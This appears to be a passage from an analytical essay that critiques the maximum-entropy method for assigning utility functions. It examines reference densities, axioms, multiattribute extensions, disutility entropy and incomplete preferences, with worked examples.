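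The size of the effect depends on how the evidence arose. If an adviser lowered the sure amount from $60 a dollar at a time and the client hesitated at $40, a near tie at $40 is a good guess. If the adviser just happened to see her take $40, she might have taken $20 too. Jaeger makes a similar point with a two-party election in which one party is known to have at least 5% of the vote and the other at least 55%. Maximum entropy gives the smaller party 45%, and the centre of mass gives it 25%. But if those minimums come from a partial count, with 60% of the votes in, the best estimate is about 8%. The centre of mass is the better default when nobody selected the choice for being close, but an adviser who knows why a question came up can do better than either rule.

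### How far the average should move

An adviser often knows only the direction of a client's risk preference, for example that she is risk averse. Her utility density then never rises as the amount increases. A flat density meets that condition and has the highest entropy, so the maximum-entropy method represents her as risk neutral. Abbas fixes this by choosing a reference density that falls as the amount rises, but the adviser still has to decide how steeply it falls, and knowing that the client is risk averse doesn't settle that.

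The centralized steps do supply a size, but it depends on how finely the adviser divides the range. For a risk-averse client and amounts from $0 to $100, two equal intervals give $50 a utility of 0.75. Ten intervals give it 0.82, and the figure approaches 0.85 as the intervals shrink. *Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* gives a formula for the limiting curve and notes that it divides the area above the straight line in half. But many other curves do too, including the cube root, which gives $50 a utility of 0.79.

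In the party problem, Kim's own utility for $50 was 0.67. If an adviser had known only the range and that she was risk averse, the adviser's estimate would have been 0.17 too low with maximum entropy and 0.18 too high with the limiting centralized curve.

Researchers can't easily use simulations to choose between such rules. In tests of rank-based weights, they draw "true" weights at random and count how often each rule ranks the options correctly. Kunsch and Ishizaka (2019) show in *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* that which rule performs best depends entirely on how the researcher defines the set of possible true weights.

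*Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach* can start from rank-order-centroid weights and then use minimum cross-entropy to fit whatever else an expert has said, such as the ratio between two values. However, it applies the formula to the values of ranked alternatives rather than to the steps between them.

### Corners are not always a good guide to the centre

The average of the corners equals the centre of mass for a triangle and its counterparts with more steps, but for other shapes the two can differ widely. Suppose the adviser knows the traveller's ranking of the four cities and then learns only that she prefers Bangkok for sure to a 10% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Bangkok's utility must be at least 0.1, which cuts a small tip off the triangle of possible steps and replaces one corner with two that are close together. The average of the corners shifts towards them, so Bangkok's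 utility falls from 0.67 to 0.55, although the new fact counts in Bangkok's favour. The centre of mass hardly moves, giving 0.673, and maximum entropy still gives 0.67.

The vague answer between 0.6 and 0.7 causes the same problem. The compatible set then has eleven corners, and averaging them makes the second of the five steps the largest, at 0.30 compared with 0.20 for the first. The answer gives no reason to favour the second step. An adviser who wants the average should compute the set's centre of mass rather than average the corners. When there are too many steps to do this exactly, the adviser can draw utility functions at random from the simplex, discard those that conflict with the person's choices, and average the rest.

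## What counts as a neutral starting point

If an adviser knows only that the outcomes range from $0 to $100 and that the client prefers more money to less, Abbas's method returns a straight-line utility function. This treats the client as risk neutral, so she would value $50 for sure and a coin toss between $0 and $100 equally. The method departs from the straight line only as far as further evidence requires, so the advice depends heavily on whether that line is a neutral starting point.

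### The case for risk neutrality

Under Abbas's standard for "unbiased" utilities, an adviser is biased if they assume without evidence that a stranger is risk averse or risk seeking.

Abbas supports this with the exponential family, in which γ is positive for people who dislike risk and negative for people who like it. On a range from 0 to 1, the entropy works out as

h = 1 − γ/(e^γ − 1) − ln(γ/(1 − e^(−γ))).

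The entropy of an exponential utility function approaches its maximum of 0 as the risk-aversion coefficient γ approaches 0 and the function becomes a straight line. The entropy is about −0.04 when γ is ±1, −0.31 when γ is ±3, and −0.65 when γ is ±5. Abbas concludes that the straight line favors neither risk aversion nor risk seeking, because it lies on the boundary between them.

The entropy formula treats risk aversion and risk seeking alike, but this gives an adviser no reason to think that clients are equally likely to have either attitude. Flipping any density from left to right leaves its entropy the same, and flipping the density of a risk-averse exponential utility function produces that of a risk-seeking one. The two would have equal entropy even if everyone were risk averse.

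### Whether clients are risk neutral

Most people seem to be risk averse when large sums are at stake. They buy insurance, which usually costs more than it pays out on average, and they expect a higher average return from shares than from safe bonds. But many people with insurance also buy lottery tickets, and some of the students whose answers Pires and colleagues analysed came out as risk seeking. Still, if most clients are risk averse, a straight-line utility function is a biased estimate, because its errors don't cancel out on average.

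Suppose an adviser thinks that four in five clients have a γ of 3 and the rest have a γ of −3. The utility of $50 is about 0.82 for the larger group and 0.18 for the smaller one, so the adviser's average is 0.69. Assigning 0.5 would ignore what the adviser knows about people. Even if the two groups were the same size, the averages wouldn't form a straight line, because the average utility would be 0.5 for $50 but 0.31, not 0.25, for $25.

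Abbas allows an adviser to assume risk aversion when "there is preference information to support it", but it isn't clear whether knowledge about other people counts. If it does, the straight line will rarely be the right default, because advisers nearly always have some such knowledge. If it doesn't, advisers who follow the method must set aside relevant evidence.

Risk neutrality is much easier to defend when the stakes are small, because any smooth utility function is almost straight over a short enough range. The simulated decision maker with a risk tolerance of $300,000 would give up less than half a cent to avoid a coin toss between $0 and $100, but she values a coin toss between $0 and $1 million at $197,000. The maximum-entropy function is a straight line in both cases. An adviser who relies on it for the $100 toss will give good advice because her utility function is smooth, not because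 a straight line has the highest entropy.

### Measuring the same money differently

Suppose a client can choose between $25 for sure and a 40% chance of $100. A straight-line utility function, running from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100, gives $25 a utility of 0.25. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.4, so the client's adviser recommends it.

Another adviser has the same information but records each sum as the square root of its dollar amount. The range now runs from 0 to 10, and $25 becomes 5. Spreading utility evenly over this range gives $25 a utility of 0.5, so this adviser recommends the sure sum.

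Two advisers may know exactly the same things about a client and still assign her different utilities, just because they measured her money differently. Abbas rules this out by adopting a requirement from Jaynes that an adviser should assign the same utilities in two problems with the same preference information.

Spreading utility evenly has no definite meaning until someone has chosen a scale to spread it over. Every continuous, strictly increasing utility function is a straight line on some scale, because the function itself can serve as the scale. An adviser who spreads utility evenly could therefore arrive at any such function by choosing the scale.

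The entropies of the two functions show how the choice of scale reverses their order:

| Utility function | Entropy in dollars | Entropy in square roots of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in dollars | 4.61 | 2.11 |
| Square root of dollars | 4.30 | 2.30 |

If y = g(x) is the new scale, the utility density per unit of y is u(x)/g′(x). The entropy on the new scale is therefore

h(u) + ∫ u(x) ln g′(x) dx.

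Changing dollars to cents makes g′(x) equal to 100 everywhere, which adds ln 100 to the entropy of every density, so the same density still has the highest entropy. Dionisio and Reis mention this kind of change when they note that the entropy of a continuous distribution isn't scale invariant. Taking square roots of the amounts gives g′(x) = 1/(2√x), which is larger for small amounts, so the extra term favors utility functions that rise steeply at the bottom of the range.

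### What the reference density assumes

Relative entropy avoids this problem because it uses the ratio u(x)/q(x), where q is the reference density. Changing the scale from x to g(x) divides both densities by g′(x), so the ratio stays the same. If an adviser starts with a uniform density in dollars and changes the scale to y = √x, the density becomes y/50. With no other information, the method returns that density, and $25 still has a utility of 0.25.

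Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, shows why the entropy formula needs a reference density. If the choice of coordinates carries no information, the formula can use a probability density only through its ratio to some other density. To determine which density, Caticha adds the requirement that people shouldn't change their minds without new information. The other density must then be the one they started with.

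For utilities, this means the reference density is the adviser's opinion of the client before learning anything about her. Choosing a uniform density in dollars means assuming that every dollar matters equally to her. Abbas wanted to avoid making such assumptions about her preferences without evidence.

Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, suggests a more modest interpretation for probabilities, in which the starting density can be seen as a geometric factor that describes the coordinates rather than as information like a measured average. This makes sense in physics, where, according to Caticha, Jaynes assumed an underlying physical measure. Preferences don't seem to have an equivalent, because equal sums of money may matter very differently to a client, whereas equal distances along a ruler don't depend on anyone's opinion.

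### Defending a starting point

An adviser could argue that dollars are the natural unit for money, but this would only justify counting money in dollars. It wouldn't show that the client values each dollar equally. Someone who receives $20 and then $30 has $50, while the square roots of those amounts don't add up in the same way. Agreeing to use dollars would also stop advisers from reaching different answers by accident.

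Many other outcomes have no natural unit. For example, people commonly describe a journey by either its speed or its duration in hours. A 60-mile journey takes three hours at 20 miles per hour, two hours at 30 and one hour at 60. Suppose the slowest journey has a utility of 0 and the fastest a utility of 1. Spreading the utility evenly over speeds gives the two-hour journey 0.25, while spreading it evenly over hours gives 0.5.

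Abbas doesn't always use dollars either. In an example about surgery, the utility density is uniform over a value calculated from both health and consumption. With the trade-off Abbas plots between the two, the patient is risk averse about consumption.

Abbas advises matching the reference density to what the adviser already knows about the client's attitude to risk. This is sensible, but a density chosen this way cannot be called neutral.

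In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas also suggests borrowing "uninformative" densities from statistics. The example is 1/x, which Harold Jeffreys proposed for unknown positive quantities. It leads to a logarithmic utility function, in which every doubling of the amount adds the same utility. This partly solves the scale problem, because switching to square roots, or to any other power of the amount, doesn't change the answer.

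But the area under 1/x is infinite near zero, so 1/x can't cover a range that starts at $0. If the lowest outcome is $1, then $25 has a utility of 0.70. If the lowest is one cent, its utility is 0.85. The utility also depends on whether x is the prize or the client's total wealth. For a client with $10,000 in savings, a logarithmic function of wealth is almost straight between $10,000 and $10,100.

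| What the utility is spread evenly over | Range of prizes | Utility of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of dollars | $0 to $100 | 0.06 |
| Dollars | $0 to $100 | 0.25 |
| Square roots of dollars | $0 to $100 | 0.50 |
| Logarithms of dollars | $1 to $100 | 0.70 |
| Logarithms of total wealth, with $10,000 in savings | $0 to $100 | 0.25 |

Abbas's two proposals are also hard to reconcile. A logarithmic utility function implies that the client is risk averse, which counts as bias by Abbas's own standard if the adviser has no evidence of risk aversion. Yet Abbas calls the density that produces this function uninformative.

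### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Abbas restates for utilities four axioms that Shore and Johnson introduced in 1980 for revising probabilities under new constraints. Their guiding idea was that different ways of solving the same problem should give the same answer. Shore and Johnson concluded that the only acceptable rule is to minimize relative entropy.

*Uniqueness* requires the method to assign exactly one set of utilities. Abbas argues that someone without unique utilities can become a "money pump", a person who chooses A over B and also B over A, and pays to switch each time. But such a person has contradictory preferences, whereas an adviser with several candidate utility functions only lacks information. Suppose Bangkok's utility could be anything from 0.5 to 1. A dealer offers to swap the traveller's Bangkok ticket for a 60% chance of Cardiff, and later to swap it back, for $1 each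 time. An adviser who approves a trade only when every candidate function favors it will refuse both offers, so the traveller loses no money.

Under a looser rule, where the adviser approves any trade that at least one candidate function favors, she could pay $1 to get the lottery and another $1 to get her ticket back. This loss comes from the rule for accepting trades, so the adviser can prevent it without settling on one utility function. Abbas also argues that solving the same problem twice in the same way should give the same answer. This is a reasonable requirement, but any fixed rule meets it, including one that always picks the center of the compatible set.

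*Invariance* requires the utilities to be the same whichever coordinates the adviser uses. The reason for this axiom carries over well to utility, since a client's preferences don't depend on how an adviser labels the outcomes. Abbas gives the example of assigning a utility density for two attributes in either Cartesian or polar coordinates. Maximum entropy fails this test. Suppose the possible combinations fill a quarter of a disc with a radius of 1, and nothing else is known. Maximum entropy then gives a uniform density in whichever coordinates the adviser uses, which puts 1/4 of the total within a distance of 1/2 from the corner in Cartesian coordinates, but 1/2 of the total there in polar coordinates. Minimum cross-entropy passes if the adviser also converts the reference density, so the axiom supports minimum cross-entropy rather than maximum entropy.

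*System independence* applies when a client cares about two things, such as income and health. If her attitude to risk in each doesn't depend on how much she has of the other, and the adviser learns something about each separately, the joint density should be the product of the two separate ones. Caticha defends the equivalent rule for probabilities as a matter of caution, arguing that people who have reason to believe two systems are independent should keep believing it until they have evidence of a connection. The same reasoning works for preferences if the adviser already has grounds to think the client's attitudes are independent, but it doesn't provide those grounds.

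The independence axiom also produces the logarithm in the entropy formula. In Caticha's derivation, the other requirements leave part of the formula open, and independence fixes it. So an adviser whose client cares only about money still has to justify the formula by how it would treat a client who cares about two things.

*Subset independence* concerns information about only part of a problem. Abbas states it for two attributes. If an adviser learns something about a client's preferences for one attribute at a given level of the other, updating the utility function for that level should give results consistent with updating the overall function for the first attribute. Caticha uses a simpler requirement called locality, under which information about one part of a range doesn't change how the probability is divided within the rest.

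Locality is harder to defend for preferences, because a person's answers about one part of a range are often evidence about the rest. Kim's utilities of 0.32 for $20 and 0.57 for $40 suggest that extra dollars matter less to her as the amount grows. If these are her only answers, maximum entropy still spreads the remaining 0.43 evenly from $40 to $100, which treats her as risk neutral over that range.

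### Whether the axioms lead only to entropy

Even for probabilities, the axioms may not single out one formula. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the proofs of uniqueness are flawed or depend on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the axioms also allows rules that maximize a Rényi entropy, which has the form

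(1/(1 − α)) log(p₁^α + … + pₙ^α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon's entropy. When α is 2, the list with the smallest sum of squares has the highest value.

The difference can affect the traveller's choice. Suppose she ranks her four cities as before and is indifferent between two gambles, one giving Lisbon or Bangkok with equal chance and the other giving a 25% chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. Shannon's entropy gives the steps (0.116, 0.268, 0.616), the same numbers as for the three-sided die, so Bangkok's utility is 0.38. The Rényi entropy with α = 2 gives (0.083, 0.333, 0.583), so Bangkok's utility is 0.42. If a friend offers her a 40% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, for her Bangkok ticket, she should accept under Shannon's entropy and refuse under Rényi's.

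A different set of axioms may suit Abbas better. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, describes axioms that apply to any list of positive numbers, not just probabilities, and that lead only to minimizing relative entropy. One axiom, weak scaling, requires an adviser who learns only the sum of two entries to divide it in the same proportions as in the starting list. Another, transitivity, allows the adviser to apply some constraints first and the rest later without changing the answer. Dropping either of these axioms allows other rules.

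These conditions seem fairly natural for utility steps. Csiszár requires every entry to be strictly positive, partly to avoid concluding that an event has probability zero, but a utility step of zero only means that the person is indifferent between two neighbouring outcomes, which is common. Csiszár's axioms also take a starting list as given, so an adviser can't use them to decide which list is neutral.

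Caticha is wary of extending the method beyond probabilities. John Skilling had applied similar axioms to other positive quantities, such as the brightness of points in an image. According to Caticha, the wider scope makes the method riskier and its axioms harder to justify.

### La Mura and Herfert

Pierfrancesco La Mura connected entropy with expected utility in a 1999 doctoral thesis, three years before Abbas's first proposal. Dionisio and Reis list five axioms from La Mura's 2003 paper, which together lead to maximizing the entropy of a person's preference ordering. Four have the same names as Abbas's axioms, and the fifth is called "no information". Having a separate axiom for the no-information case makes the argument clearer, because the other four can't supply a starting point.

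Herfert (2006), in *Nonparametric Inference of Utilites*, set out to apply La Mura's approach to consumers but arrived at a different method. Herfert rescales the utilities themselves, rather than the steps between them, so that they formally become a probability distribution. With four products and no evidence, each product gets 1/4, so the consumer is indifferent among them. Abbas's method would start from a ranking and make the steps between the products equal, which describes a consumer who prefers each product to the one ranked below it by the same amount.

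Herfert's rescaling also makes the entropy depend on where the utility scale starts, which has nothing to do with the consumer's preferences. For example, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 3, but when each list is scaled to sum to one, the first has an entropy of 0.92 bits and the second has 1.46 bits. Abbas avoids this problem by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0.

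Herfert compares the method with conjoint analysis, a popular marketing technique that estimates how much each feature of a product contributes to its appeal. In its usual form, conjoint analysis adds these contributions together, so it can't represent perfect complements, such as left and right shoes, where one is useless without the other. Herfert's method doesn't assume that contributions add up, and Herfert reports that it competes well with conjoint analysis.

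Herfert simulated the consumers in these tests, choosing their utility functions and generating their answers, so the estimates could be checked against the true functions. The tests covered several kinds of preferences, including ones that conjoint analysis can't represent, and showed that the method can recover such preferences when they exist. The tests didn't measure how often real consumers have these preferences, or whether an even starting point is close to what they want.

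## Outcomes with several attributes

Sums of money are already ranked, but a patient choosing a treatment may care about both her health and her income, which decision analysts call attributes of the outcome. She can't rank good health on a low income against poor health on a high income until she decides how much of one she would give up for the other.

The analogy with probability also weakens. For two uncertain quantities, the cumulative distribution gives the chance that both are at or below given values. It is zero when either quantity is at the bottom of its range, and it never gives a rectangle of values a negative probability. A utility function for two attributes needs neither property, since it only has to rise when either attribute improves. Abbas drops both conditions for general utility functions in *Background and Research Overview*.

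### Reducing the attributes to a single value

One solution is to use a value function, which gives every combination of attributes a single number, with higher numbers for combinations the person prefers. The adviser can then treat value like money and have utility rise at a constant rate as value increases.

This works even when more of an attribute isn't always better. In *Attribute Dominance Utility*, Abbas and Howard (2005) devised a value function for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich that depends on the thickness of each layer and has a best thickness for each.

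In Abbas's surgery example, x is consumption, from $0 to $1 million, and y is health, from 0 for instant painless death to 1 for the patient's current health with no disability. With x in millions of dollars, the value function is

V(x, y) = y·x^η.

The exponent η means that, for small changes, a 1% loss of consumption is as bad for the patient as an η% loss of health. If the adviser knows nothing else, maximum entropy makes the utility density uniform over value, so utility equals value. In full health, the utility of consumption is therefore x^η. The patient is risk averse about consumption if η is below 1 and risk seeking if it is above 1. With η = 0.7, which Abbas plots, a coin toss between $0 and $1 million is worth about $371,000 to her. With η = 2, it would be worth about $707,000.

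The adviser never asked her about risk, and she could have revealed η entirely through choices between sure things. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives a formula that shows where the attitude to risk comes from:

risk aversion about x = (risk aversion about value) × ∂V/∂x − (∂²V/∂x²)/(∂V/∂x).

Maximum entropy makes the first term zero. What remains is the curvature of the value function, which here gives (1 − η)/x.

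That curvature is partly arbitrary. As Abbas notes, any increasing transformation of a value function ranks the outcomes the same way. Raising y·x^0.7 to the power 1/0.7 gives x·y^1.43, which expresses the same trade-offs but makes the patient risk neutral about consumption. In the 2010 version of the example, Abbas puts the exponent on health instead of consumption. The table shows what maximum entropy implies for three value functions that describe the same trade-offs.

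| Value function | Sure consumption as good as a coin toss between $0 and $1 million, in full health | Sure health level as good as a coin toss between death and full health, with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| y·x^0.7 | $371,000 | 0.50 |
| x·y^1.43 | $500,000 | 0.62 |
| y²·x^1.4 | $610,000 | 0.71 |

The problem of the measurement scale arises here too. Abbas recommends measuring value in money where possible, and x·y^1.43 does so, because it equals the consumption in full health that the patient would like as much as the combination (x, y). But this doesn't solve the problem, because it again assumes that she is risk neutral about dollars.

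Once the patient answers a question about risks to money, the adviser can use her trade-offs between money and health to work out an answer about risks to health. Suppose she says that the coin toss over consumption is worth $300,000 to her. Then $300,000 in full health has a utility of 0.5, and so does every combination she likes equally, such as $1 million with a health level of 0.43. All three value functions then imply that, with $1 million, this health level is as good as a coin toss between death and full health.

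### The joint utility density

Abbas also applies the analogy to both attributes at once, using a joint utility density:

u(x, y) = ∂²U/∂x∂y.

Adding up this density over a rectangle, with x from a to b and y from c to d, gives

U(b, d) − U(a, d) − U(b, c) + U(a, c).

This is how much more the patient gains from raising her consumption from a to b when her health is d than when it is c. With one attribute, the density measures how much an extra dollar adds to utility, while the joint density measures how much an improvement in health changes the value of that dollar. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of two single-attribute functions, the joint density is zero everywhere, however much she cares about each attribute.

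The joint density behaves like a probability density if it is never negative and the utility function has attribute dominance, which means that the worst level of either attribute makes the whole outcome as bad as possible. For example, no amount of money improves an outcome in which the person dies. Under these two conditions, the density sums to 1, and adding it up from the worst outcome to (x, y) gives U(x, y). According to *Attribute Dominance Utility*, utility functions with attribute dominance appear in many practical cases.

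Suppose the adviser knows the utility of each level of consumption in full health, Uₓ(x), and of each level of health at the highest consumption, U_y(y). Each constraint involves only one attribute, so the exponential in the general solution splits into a factor for x and a factor for y. The joint density is therefore the product of the two single-attribute densities, and

U(x, y) = Uₓ(x)·U_y(y).

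Suppose half the maximum consumption has a utility of 0.6 in full health, and half of full health has a utility of 0.5 at maximum consumption. Having half of both then has a utility of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The utilities multiply in the same way as the probabilities of independent events.

### What the product assumes about the person

The product implies utility independence, meaning that the patient's attitude to risk in health doesn't depend on her income, and vice versa. The system independence axiom requires the product when the adviser knows that utility independence holds. Here, the adviser gets the product only because nobody has asked about dependence.

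In an example from Abbas, a cancer patient is choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. In full health, she is risk neutral about consumption. She is risk averse about her quality of life, and more so the less she consumes, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1/(0.3 + x), where x is her consumption in millions of dollars.

Suppose one treatment leaves her with half of full quality of life for certain, while another offers a 70% chance of full quality and a 30% chance of the worst. If the worst quality is worth 0 and full quality is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.70. When her consumption is $1 million, half quality is worth 0.60 to her, so she should take the gamble. When her consumption is $100,000, half quality is worth 0.78, so she should choose the sure result. The product gives 0.60 at every level of consumption, so if the adviser used it, he or she would recommend the gamble in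 both cases. Her utility function is consistent with everything the adviser knew and has a positive joint density, but its entropy is lower than the product's.

Abbas estimates from a sensitivity analysis that an adviser who wrongly assumes independence could get about 25% of decisions wrong, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The estimate comes from one family of utility functions, so the error rate for real clients could be quite different.

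The joint-density approach can also give different utilities from the value-function approach. The surgery patient's function y·x^0.7 has attribute dominance, so an adviser who knows her trade-offs can use either approach. Maximizing the entropy of the joint density among all utility functions with those trade-offs gives y^1.21·x^0.85. The coin toss between $0 and $1 million is then worth about $442,000 to her, instead of $371,000. The adviser has the same information in both cases, so Abbas's requirement that the same information should lead to the same utilities rules out using both approaches.

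### When the joint density is negative

Sütçü (2022), in *Disutility Entropy in Multi-attribute Utility Analysis*, objects that the joint density can be negative. The example is

U(x, y) = 1 − e^(−x−y),

whose cross-derivative is −e^(−x−y). Entropy requires the logarithm of the density, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

Such preferences are common. Let x and y be a person's income in two successive years, each from 0 to 1, and suppose she cares only about the total and is risk averse. If utility is scaled so that two bad years have a utility of 0 and two good years have a utility of 1, one good year and one bad year have a utility of 0.73. She prefers a coin toss that decides which year is good to a coin toss between two good years and two bad ones, because the second has an expected utility of 0.5. Extra income in one year matters less to her if the other year is good, so the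 cross-derivative is negative.

A value function avoids the problem, because the adviser can take total income as the value and never needs a cross-derivative. Sütçü wants to work with the attributes directly instead.

### Disutility entropy

Sütçü's solution is to replace the density with the disutility, D = 1 − U, and maximize

−∫∫ D(x, y) ln D(x, y) dx dy.

Disutility lies between 0 and 1, so this quantity is always defined and never negative. It is modelled on cumulative residual entropy, a measure for probability distributions that uses the probability of exceeding each value instead of the density.

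In one example, the adviser knows the integrals of x·D and y·D. Sütçü's solution is D = e^(−λ₁x − λ₂y), so U = 1 − e^(−λ₁x − λ₂y). When both multipliers are 1, this is the function that has no joint entropy. If the adviser also knows the integral of xy·D, the exponent gains a term in xy, so the person's attitude to risk in one attribute depends on the other.

The solution in this example is missing a factor of 1/e that Sütçü includes elsewhere in the paper. With that factor, the worst outcome has a disutility of 0.37 instead of 1. Sütçü considers it an advantage that the method needs no constraint to fix the scale, but without one, the utilities may not run from 0 to 1.

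The method's weakness is clearest when there are no constraints. The quantity −D ln D is highest when D is 1/e, so the method gives every outcome the same utility, 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Even if the adviser sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, every outcome in between still gets 0.63. Bangkok and Lisbon get the same utility, although the traveller ranked Bangkok higher. For money from $0 to $100, these utilities imply that the client would take $1 for sure over a 60% chance of $100.

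This function avoids two earlier problems. Adding a city to the list doesn't change Bangkok's utility, and measuring money in square roots of dollars doesn't change the utility of $25. But the function is hardly neutral, because it attributes to the client a large jump in utility at each end of the range and complete indifference in between. It also depends on applying the formula to disutility. Applying it to utility instead would give every middle outcome a utility of 0.37, and the client would then prefer the 60% chance of $100 to $99 for sure.

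Sütçü tests the method on Kim's party problem and reports a good match with Kim's own utility function, but the constraints as printed contradict each other. They require the disutility to add up to 0.68 between $0 and $20 but only 0.43 between $0 and $40, which is impossible if disutility is never negative. These numbers are Kim's disutilities at $20 and $40. If the adviser uses them that way and requires that utility never fall as money increases, the solution is a step function that gives every amount from $50 to just under $90 a utility of 0.67. Kim's own utility for $70 is about 0.83, and ordinary maximum entropy gave 0.81.

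For two attributes, Sütçü also uses a second definition of disutility,

U(x*, y*) − U(x, y*) − U(x*, y) + U(x, y),

where x* and y* are the best levels. This is the total joint density between (x, y) and the best outcome, so it is negative whenever the cross-derivative is negative throughout that region. For the person with two years of income, it is −0.46 at the worst outcome. The logarithm is undefined again, so the repair works only with one minus the utility.

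### Separating out the interaction

A less drastic repair was already available in *An Information Theory For Preferences*, where Abbas splits a general two-attribute utility function into three parts:

U(x, y) = kₓU₁(x) + k_yU₂(y) + kₓ_yC(x, y).

Here U₁ and U₂ describe the utility of each attribute when the other is at its worst, C describes how the two interact, and all three functions run from 0 to 1. For the person with two years of income, kₓ and k_y are both 0.73, so kₓ_y must be −0.46. Dividing the interaction by this negative number makes the density of C positive, so its entropy is defined. If the adviser knows these weights and how she values each year's income when the other year's is lowest and when it is highest, maximum entropy recovers her utility function exactly.

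It does so because her attitude to risk in one year doesn't depend on her income in the other. The adviser also has to ask more questions, and the repair fails if the cross-derivative is positive for some outcomes and negative for others.

Abbas (2009), in *Multiattribute Utility Copulas*, handles dependence differently, combining single-attribute utility functions through a formula called a utility copula. In a worked example from the 2010 tutorial, the adviser can adjust one number in the formula until the trade-offs match the client's. The cross-derivative can be negative or positive, depending on the copula. The adviser still has to choose a family of formulas, but the client's answers, rather than an entropy rule, then determine how strongly the attributes interact.

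## Whether the assigned numbers are the person's own values

Suppose a patient ranks a cure above her present state and her present state above death, and then becomes too ill to answer more questions. Abbas's method makes the two utility steps equal, so her present state gets a utility of 0.5. Her doctors can offer an operation that cures 60% of patients and kills the rest. Its expected utility is 0.6, so an adviser who uses the method recommends it.

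She might have refused even if the operation cured 90% of patients. If she lives fairly comfortably as she is, she may value her present state at 0.95. The actual operation would then lower her expected utility by 0.35, as much as moving 35 percentage points of probability from cure to death. With the same ranking, she may instead be in such pain that she values her present state at 0.1 and would accept a 15% chance of a cure.

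### What the number could mean

An adviser who gives the patient's present state a utility of 0.5 could be making any of three claims.

| Reading | What the adviser claims | What would show that 0.5 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The patient is indifferent between her present state and an even chance of cure or death | She prefers one to the other |
| Estimate | On the evidence available, 0.5 is the best guess at her utility | The evidence supports a different guess |
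| Convention | Advisers should act on 0.5 until they learn more | Patients would do better if advisers acted on another number, or on none |

If her utility turns out to be 0.95, the description was false, but the estimate may still have been reasonable, just as a 50% forecast of rain can be reasonable even if the day stays dry.

Some of Abbas's wording suggests that the assigned numbers are estimates of the person's own values. He states the principle as a rule for "making inferences on the basis of partial preference information", and his averaging derivation treats the unknown utilities as random variables "from the decision analyst's viewpoint". But he then separates that analysis from the problem he wants to solve, which is to assign one value to each outcome, and he describes the analyst as doing this "on behalf of the decision maker". An analyst acting on someone's behalf may need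 only a workable number. Abbas also writes that a utility function simply represents the decision maker's preferences. This sounds like a description, but it may only explain what a utility means, without implying that the assigned ones are accurate.

His followers mostly treat the numbers as estimates. Dionisio and Reis present the method as an efficient way to estimate any agent's utility function. Hadfi and Ito write of a "true" list of utility steps and imagine an observer whose estimate of someone's preferences approaches that list as information arrives. But they also have the decision maker use new information to update the preferences, so it isn't clear whether the observer is learning about fixed preferences or tracking changing ones.

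In most of Abbas's cases, including the patient and the rival bidder, the assigned numbers are most fairly read as estimates of the person's own values. They make more sense as a convention for the committee that has agreed only on a ranking, because it may have no utility values to estimate.

### The argument, premise by premise

Abbas doesn't set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

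1. The person has a complete utility function.
2. The adviser knows only some constraints on it.
3. An adviser shouldn't assume preferences without evidence for them.
4. The maximum-entropy utility function assumes no such preferences.
5. The adviser should therefore assign the maximum-entropy utility function.

The published criticisms of the method, in *Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* and in work by Pires and colleagues and by Sütçü, mostly concern technical problems. None of these critics seems to have asked whether the assigned numbers are the person's own values. The case against premise 1 comes from general work on preferences that doesn't discuss Abbas. The objections to premise 4 and to the conclusion follow from general points about evidence, and nobody seems to have published them as criticisms of this method.

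### People without a complete utility function

Abbas admits that his requirements "may seem difficult at first" and defends them by pointing out that anyone who prefers more money to less can rank sums of money. But completeness also requires a person to rank lotteries. The patient can rank cure, her present state and death without hesitation and still have no settled view about an operation with a 70% chance of a cure.

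Abbas adds that maximum-entropy utilities satisfy the main axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, since every outcome gets exactly one number. Any list of utilities would do the same, so satisfying the axioms shows that the adviser's list is complete but not that the patient's preferences were complete before the adviser wrote it.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of utility theory that doesn't assume preferences are complete. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because it is false of real people and hard to accept even as a standard for them. In this theory, if a person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but a lottery can have higher expected utility without being preferred. Aumann (1964) later reported that one of the theorems was false as first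 stated and gave stronger conditions under which it holds, but this correction doesn't affect the reasons for doubting the axiom.

Suppose the patient would refuse any operation with less than a 60% chance of a cure and accept any with more than an 85% chance, but has no preference in between. Her preferences can be represented by the range of utilities from 0.6 to 0.85 for her present state, but not by any single utility. She prefers the operation if its expected utility is higher than every value in the range, prefers her present state if it is lower than every value, and otherwise has no preference.

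A set of expected utilities can represent preferences under quite general conditions. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, proved this for any preferences that meet their axioms, which don't include completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved a similar result for lotteries, using a set of utility functions that is unique in a well-defined sense.

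The patient's range looks just like a compatible set, but learning more about her present preferences wouldn't shrink it, as it can a compatible set, because the range already describes those preferences fully. An adviser who applied maximum entropy to it would still give her present state a utility of 0.6, the value in the range that makes the steps most even. The adviser would then recommend an operation with a 62% chance of a cure, although she has no preference for it.

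Abbas could reply that the axioms are standards of rationality, so the patient ought to have complete preferences even if she doesn't. But she could satisfy the axioms by settling on any figure from 60% to 85%, and they give no reason to choose the one that makes the steps most even.

### Telling a missing preference from indifference

Philosophers use small improvements to tell whether someone is indifferent between two options or has no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a person who can't choose between careers in the military and the priesthood. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher military salary would lead her to choose the military. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent.

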